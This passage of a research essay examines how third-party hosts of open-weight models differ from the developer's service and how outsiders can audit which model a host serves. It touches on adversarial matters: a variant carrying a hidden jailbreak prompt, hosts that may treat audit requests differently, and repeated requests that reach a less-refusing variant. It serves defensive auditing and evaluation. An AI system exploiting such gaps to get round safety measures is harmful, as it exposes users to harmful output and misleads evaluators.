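These causes only partly support the view that differences between hosts are faults to be fixed. A host could easily raise a reply limit, which is a single setting, but it may have chosen that limit on purpose because long replies occupy expensive hardware. Artificial Analysis says hosts trade accuracy for speed and cost, and sometimes simply ship bugs.

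Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* also shows how much hosts change. On a different test, after the repairs of August 2025, Amazon had the lowest score for this model and Google Vertex the second lowest. Amazon now has the highest score and Google Vertex the lowest. Nebius, which did worst on K2-0905, matches or slightly exceeds the reference on all three models in the table. A customer who chose or rejected a host based on year-old results could easily have made the wrong decision.

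### Why Kimi K3's hosts agree so closely

The 11 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* all scored between 95% and 101%, with Moonshot's own API at 100%. DeepSeek's own service for V4 Pro scored slightly above the reference. In these two cases at least, the official API and the published weights give practically the same results on ability, so comparing a host with either would lead to the same conclusions.

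Even a six-point range may exaggerate the differences between hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* gives earlier scores of 93% for Databricks, 98% for Modal and 97% for Makora. All three later rose by two points. In between, Artificial Analysis corrected two answer keys and increased the number of repeats, so some of the increase probably came from changes to the test rather than the hosts.

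Moonshot may deserve some credit for the agreement, since it gave hosts early access and a test to pass. DigitalOcean and Baseten both used the verifier and scored 97% and 98%. But K3 also differs from GLM-5.2 in ways unrelated to testing. Its weights were already in a 4-bit format, so hosts had less to gain from compressing them. It also has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.5 terabytes, so only companies with large, modern servers can offer it. Scores for a model of similar size whose developer had no such programme would help separate these explanations.

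The British and American test of K3's hacking ability used an unnamed host before the weights were public. K3's later hosts produced similar results on the index, so if the unnamed host's set-up resembled theirs, using another host would probably have changed the test result little. But hacking tasks depend on long chains of tool calls, and the index includes no tasks as long as those in ExploitBench, so the similarity may not extend to hacking.

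### Safety depends more on the host than ability does

Neither Moonshot's six checks nor the three tests in the Endpoint Accuracy Index measure refusals, so a host could pass all of them while answering every harmful request.

Filters are the most obvious reason for hosts to differ. An R1 customer who moves from DeepSeek's API to an unfiltered host loses the 54 points that DeepSeek's filter added on HarmBench, even though the weights are the same. No host in the Endpoint Accuracy Index table falls that far below its reference on ability.

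DeepSeek's filter and Moonshot's Enforcer both exist only on the developer's own service. Without the Enforcer, some tool calls fail, so the customer soon notices that something is wrong. The filter's absence is harder to notice because everything still works, though harmful requests get answers more often.

A safety score measured through a filtered API applies to another host only if that host has a filter of similar strength. A score measured on the weights alone may understate the safety of a host that has added a filter. Evaluators who test through an API should record refusals written by the model separately from error messages and withdrawn replies, because only the model's own refusals are evidence of how the weights behave elsewhere.

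Faults in the serving stack could also change whether a model refuses, even where nobody has installed a filter. When vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, K2 continued the text instead of answering, and a model doing that may not refuse as it was trained to. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 and its distilled versions gave safer replies when forced to skip their reasoning, so a host that ignores a request for high reasoning effort might make a model look safer than it did to its evaluators. A low limit on reply length could also make a model look safer, if graders count an answer cut off partway through the reasoning as harmless.

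A model that makes too few tool calls could also appear resistant to hijacking. An agent on Nebius's K2-0905 deployment would probably have carried out fewer instructions from both an attacker and its owner, so an evaluator would need to report success on ordinary tasks alongside the hijacking rate.

Far fewer direct measurements across serving stacks cover safety than ability. Nils Durner ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family as gpt-oss-120b, on both a consumer graphics card running Hugging Face's Transformers library and a data-centre card running vLLM. The results sometimes differed by ten points or more, but because both the hardware and the software changed, the comparison can't show which was responsible. Durner also saw inconsistencies in early tests through OpenRouter.

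Artificial Analysis could fairly easily extend its work to compare safety across hosts. On December 1, 2026, it announced a Safety Index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial techniques. Running the same prompts on each host and on the unfiltered reference would show which hosts had added or lost protection. Refusal tests are cheap enough to run on each host, but the evaluator would have to repeat them whenever a host changed its filter or its engine.

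## Can an outsider tell which version an API is running?

Anyone applying a test result to a host's service needs to know which version the host is running now. An outsider who sees only the text of the replies can usually detect a different model, sometimes a 4-bit copy, and rarely an 8-bit copy.

### Two distributions and a sample from each

For any prompt *x*, a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply *y*. Let P(*y*|*x*) be the original model's distribution at the claimed settings, and Q(*y*|*x*) the distribution of replies the host's customers get. If the weights are open, an auditor can generate any number of replies from P but has to buy each reply from Q.

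The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same on the chosen prompts. A test's *power* is how often it rejects this hypothesis when it is false. Auditors set the false-alarm rate, usually at 5%, and then try to get high power with as few paid replies as possible.

A host may also send only some requests to a variant, which Cai and colleagues treat as a mixture. If a share *s* of the replies comes from a variant with distribution V, then Q = (1 − *s*)P + *s*V.

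### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the approach that later audits build on or offer alternatives to. In its main simulations, the auditor asks both the API and a reference copy of the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, and collects about ten replies per snippet from each, with up to 50 tokens per reply.

The auditor compares two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. This count is the *kernel*, or measure of similarity. The distance between P and Q, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity among the original's replies, plus the average among the host's, minus twice the average between the two groups. Suppose two replies from the original match in 20 positions on average, as do two from the host, while one from each matches in 17. The distance is 20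 + 20 − 34 = 6. If the host were running the original, the distance would be close to zero.

A permutation test shows whether a distance of 6 is larger than chance would usually produce. The auditor pools the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. These groups differ only by chance, so if fewer than 50 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of at least 6, the original difference is significant at the 5% level.

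With about 250 replies from the API, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few customers would care about. Power also fell when Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as an auditor must when an API returns only text. Even then, the test always detected a swap between model families, and 75% of the time it detected a swap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1.

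In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 deployments of four Llama models at nine companies and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's deployments failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test can't identify the cause. Perplexity's replies to the same prompt were unusually alike, which could come from a decoding setting as easily as from altered weights. Together, which openly said that it quantized models, passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

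### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, request only one reply to each, and generate 100 replies per prompt from the original model on their own machine.

They then score how unlikely each reply is under the original model by taking the logarithm of each token's rank among the original's likely next tokens and averaging over the reply. The API reply's score is converted to a percentile among the scores of the 100 local replies to the same prompt. If the API runs the original, the percentiles across all prompts should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A variant that tends to pick words the original ranks slightly lower produces too many high percentiles, which the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard check for an even spread, can detect.

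Zhu and colleagues measured the power of both tests as the share of replies from a variant rose from 0% to 100%. The table shows the average power over that range. A useless test would average about 5%, the false-alarm rate.

| Variant mixed into the replies | Prompts | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | Chat | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | Coding | 13.6% | 17.0% |
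| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | Chat | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Chat | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | Chat | 89.3% | 75.3% |

If the rank test's power against the 4-bit Gemma rose linearly from 5% with the share of replies coming from the 4-bit copy, it would reach about 73% when every reply came from that copy. This is a rough estimate, because the real relationship may well not be linear. Neither test could detect the 8-bit Gemma. Both were much better at detecting a hidden instruction that made the model ignore its safety training.

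### Why a partial swap is so hard to detect

Suppose the original model begins its reply to a question with "Yes" 50% of the time and a variant does so 60%. An auditor who knows the original's rate needs about 194 replies from the host for an 80% chance of detecting the variant at the 5% significance level.

If only 20% of the replies come from the variant, the host's rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to two. Random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of replies, so detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes about 25 times as many replies, or 4,900. With 10% swapped, the auditor would need about 19,600. Real tests use more of each reply than its first word, but Zhu and colleagues derive the same inverse-square rule for small shifts in a model's word probabilities.

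Cai and colleagues found this problem in practice when they mixed replies from 8-bit copies of 70B Llama models into the originals' replies. When 20% of the replies came from the copies, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results against 8-bit copies, so the test's power seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

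Other text-only methods did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of 8-bit copies from those of the originals, but their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to chance. Models asked about their size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores could also be misleading, since an 8-bit Llama-3-70B scored higher on GPQA-Diamond (33.2%) than the original (29.6%).

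Token probabilities help because they show how close the choice between tokens was, while the text shows only which token was chosen. In the "Yes" example, an API that reported a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.50 would reveal the difference in a single request. But Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities also varied slightly with the engine and the graphics card, so the auditor needs to know how much they can differ between two deployments of the same version. Many hosts also don't provide full token probabilities. In March 2025, DeepSeek's API returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step, Together's returned the probability of only one, and Nebius and Amazon returned none.

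### Replies that only a different model would write

Partial swaps are easier to detect when a single reply can identify the variant. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of requests needed as ln(1/δ)/(*sq*), where *s* is the share of requests swapped, *q* is the chance that a swapped reply is recognisable, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the swap. If *q* is 25% and δ is 5%, the auditor needs about 12 requests to detect a full swap and 60 to detect a 20% swap, only five times as many. The method works only if the original model almost never produces the replies used to recognise the variant.

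*API-TAIL* (2026) similarly looks for individual replies that would be odd for the claimed model at any temperature, which suggest a substitute model. An unusual temperature or system prompt instead makes all of a host's replies more or less surprising together. With 200 requests costing less than $0.16, the method detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate on honest deployments was at most 6.9%. The substitutes it describes are older, smaller or unrelated models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from even less text, using tendencies such as favouring certain numbers when asked for a random one.

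A quantized copy behaves mostly like its original, so it is seldom detectable in this way. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found recognisable differences in a 4-bit copy of a very small Qwen model, but only with suitable prompts.

### Why identical weights give different text

The simplest check would be to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and compare the host's output with output from the auditor's own copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on two models, and the APIs' outputs never exactly matched their own.

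The main reason is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. How a graphics card splits up long sums depends on how many requests it is processing together, so other customers' traffic can slightly change the numbers used to compute a reply. As with quantization, a small change can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens and so alter the rest of the reply.

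Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then the model wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in eight. The lab then rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies then matched. In a separate speed test, using these kernels increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang has since adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

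These kernels don't solve the problem for an outsider with different hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that results can still change when a host splits a model across a different number of cards. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the R1-distilled Llama 8B on three types of NVIDIA card at temperature zero. The text differed between at least two of the cards on 93% of MATH-500 problems and on every GPQA-Diamond question.

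They then fixed the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic, and this model's text became identical on all three cards. One of the other two models they tested still differed on a single problem, because they had not fixed the order in the attention layers. They also found that the chat template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, the change of date alone altered the text for up to 37.6% of prompts. An auditor in another time zone could easily mistake this difference for a swapped model.

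### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check replies without requiring an exact match. To choose a token at random, most engines add a random number to each candidate's score and pick the highest total. The random numbers come from a *seed*, so an auditor who knows the seed can add the same numbers to the original model's scores and see which token should have been picked.

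If the host chose another token, the auditor records how far its score fell below that of the auditor's own choice. A gap of 0.1 could easily come from ordinary rounding, but a gap of 3 is suspicious. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens, capping extreme values. Honest deployments matched the auditor's choice on more than 98% of tokens. The auditor can check a whole reply in one pass through the model, which is much faster than generating it.

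In more than 99.9% of comparisons, a 300-token sample from a 4-bit copy had a larger average gap than a sample from an honest host. Detecting an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. By comparison, the 250 replies in Gao and colleagues' simulations could total up to 12,500 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version of their method in which the host sends a compressed record of the model's internal values. With that record, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights.

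Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so an auditor can use the method on many hosts today. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's gaps were close to those of the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's matched those of an 8-bit copy, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference.

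This shortcut won't work for Kimi K3, because hosts that follow Moonshot's rules accept a temperature of zero but sample at 1.0, so an auditor would need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

All these methods assume that test requests get the same treatment as everyone else's, and a dishonest host may treat them differently.

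### Hardware attestation

Attestation addresses this worry by using the hardware to verify what is running. The host loads the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of the processor that the host's other software can't alter. The hardware signs a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of the software and weights inside. The customer compares it with the hash of the published files, which would differ if even one weight had been changed.

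NVIDIA's recent data-centre cards support this. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an 8B Llama model on one card. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by about 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They did not test a model the size of R1, which needs many cards working together.

Customers must still trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the host has to agree to take part. Someone also has to establish which hashes are acceptable, and that is difficult if the host uses an engine nobody else can inspect.

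Attestation also proves only which files are running. The vLLM set-up that got 218 valid tool calls from Kimi K2 could have passed attestation, because it ran Moonshot's weights and template on an unmodified public engine. An evaluator would need a behavioural check, such as Moonshot's F1 test, to discover that the combination worked badly.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace trust in the hardware, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for one token from a 7B model.

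### Whether the difference matters

Tests of whether two output distributions are equal are designed to detect any difference, while an evaluator wants to know whether a particular result would change. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time. The service had dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged it only 21% of the time.

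With enough replies, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In the "Yes" example, 19,600 replies would usually be enough to detect a one-point shift, which is well inside the five-point margin that Kaya uses for refusals. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance between two deployments and the difference in their coding scores (R² = 0.39).

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. It warns that passing doesn't prove a reseller is serving the original model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A hosted model could continue Wikipedia snippets exactly as the original does and still answer some requests that the original refuses.

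If the total variation between P and Q on a prompt is three points, the chance of a refusal, or of any other outcome, can't differ by more than three points. But small differences at each token build up over a long reply. If the two versions differ by 1% at each token, the limit after 100 tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 points, which is too loose to help an evaluator with a five-point margin.

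Comparing the outcome itself makes more sense. Gao and colleagues note that the kernel can record whether an answer is correct, which turns their method into a test of accuracy. An evaluator could record refusals in the same way. The distance would then be the squared difference in the chance of refusal, averaged over all prompts. Suppose that chance falls from 90% to 70% on one prompt and rises from 30% to 50% on another. The overall refusal rate stays at 60%, but the distance is 0.04, so the test can detect changes that cancel out in the overall rate. To show that a result transfers, the evaluator would still have to set a margin and show that the difference lies within it.

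Partial swaps look less serious by this standard on average, but someone seeking a harmful answer can keep asking. If a variant refuses ten percentage points less often and writes 20% of the replies, the host's overall refusal rate falls by only two points. If each request has an independent 20% chance of reaching the variant, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of reaching it at least once.

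### What a host would have to publish

An outside evaluation result applies only if the host discloses enough for someone to match its deployment to the one the evaluator tested.

| What the host publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights file, plus the quantization method and any sample text used | Check whether anyone has tested that exact build |
| Engine version, chat template, cache precision and tool-call parser | Set up the same serving stack |
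| Default settings, limits on reply length and any settings the host overrides | Run the test under the customer's conditions |
| Filters, with a label on every reply they block or change | Count the model's own refusals separately |
| Sampling code and a seed for each request, or token probabilities | Replay a sample of replies against the weights |
| A version label on every reply and a dated list of changes | See which test results are still current |

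A host that makes its own quantized build should also publish that build or the steps to reproduce it. Patodiya mentions work by Liu and Tsai on whether outsiders can recreate GGUF files bit for bit from their publishers' full-precision versions.

Most of this would take a host little work. Karvonen and colleagues say the core sampling code is usually a few dozen lines long, and they recommend that hosts adopt a common version so that auditors don't need a separate program for each company. Customers would need to check only a random sample of replies, since a persistent fault shows up in one.

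Some hosts will want to keep their engines private because they compete on speed. They could still publish a hash of the weights, the template, the settings and the filters, and offer a slower standard mode for audits. An audit of that mode would confirm which weights it uses. The audit's results would carry over to the fast service only if the host also let outsiders replay ordinary replies or attested that both modes used the same files.
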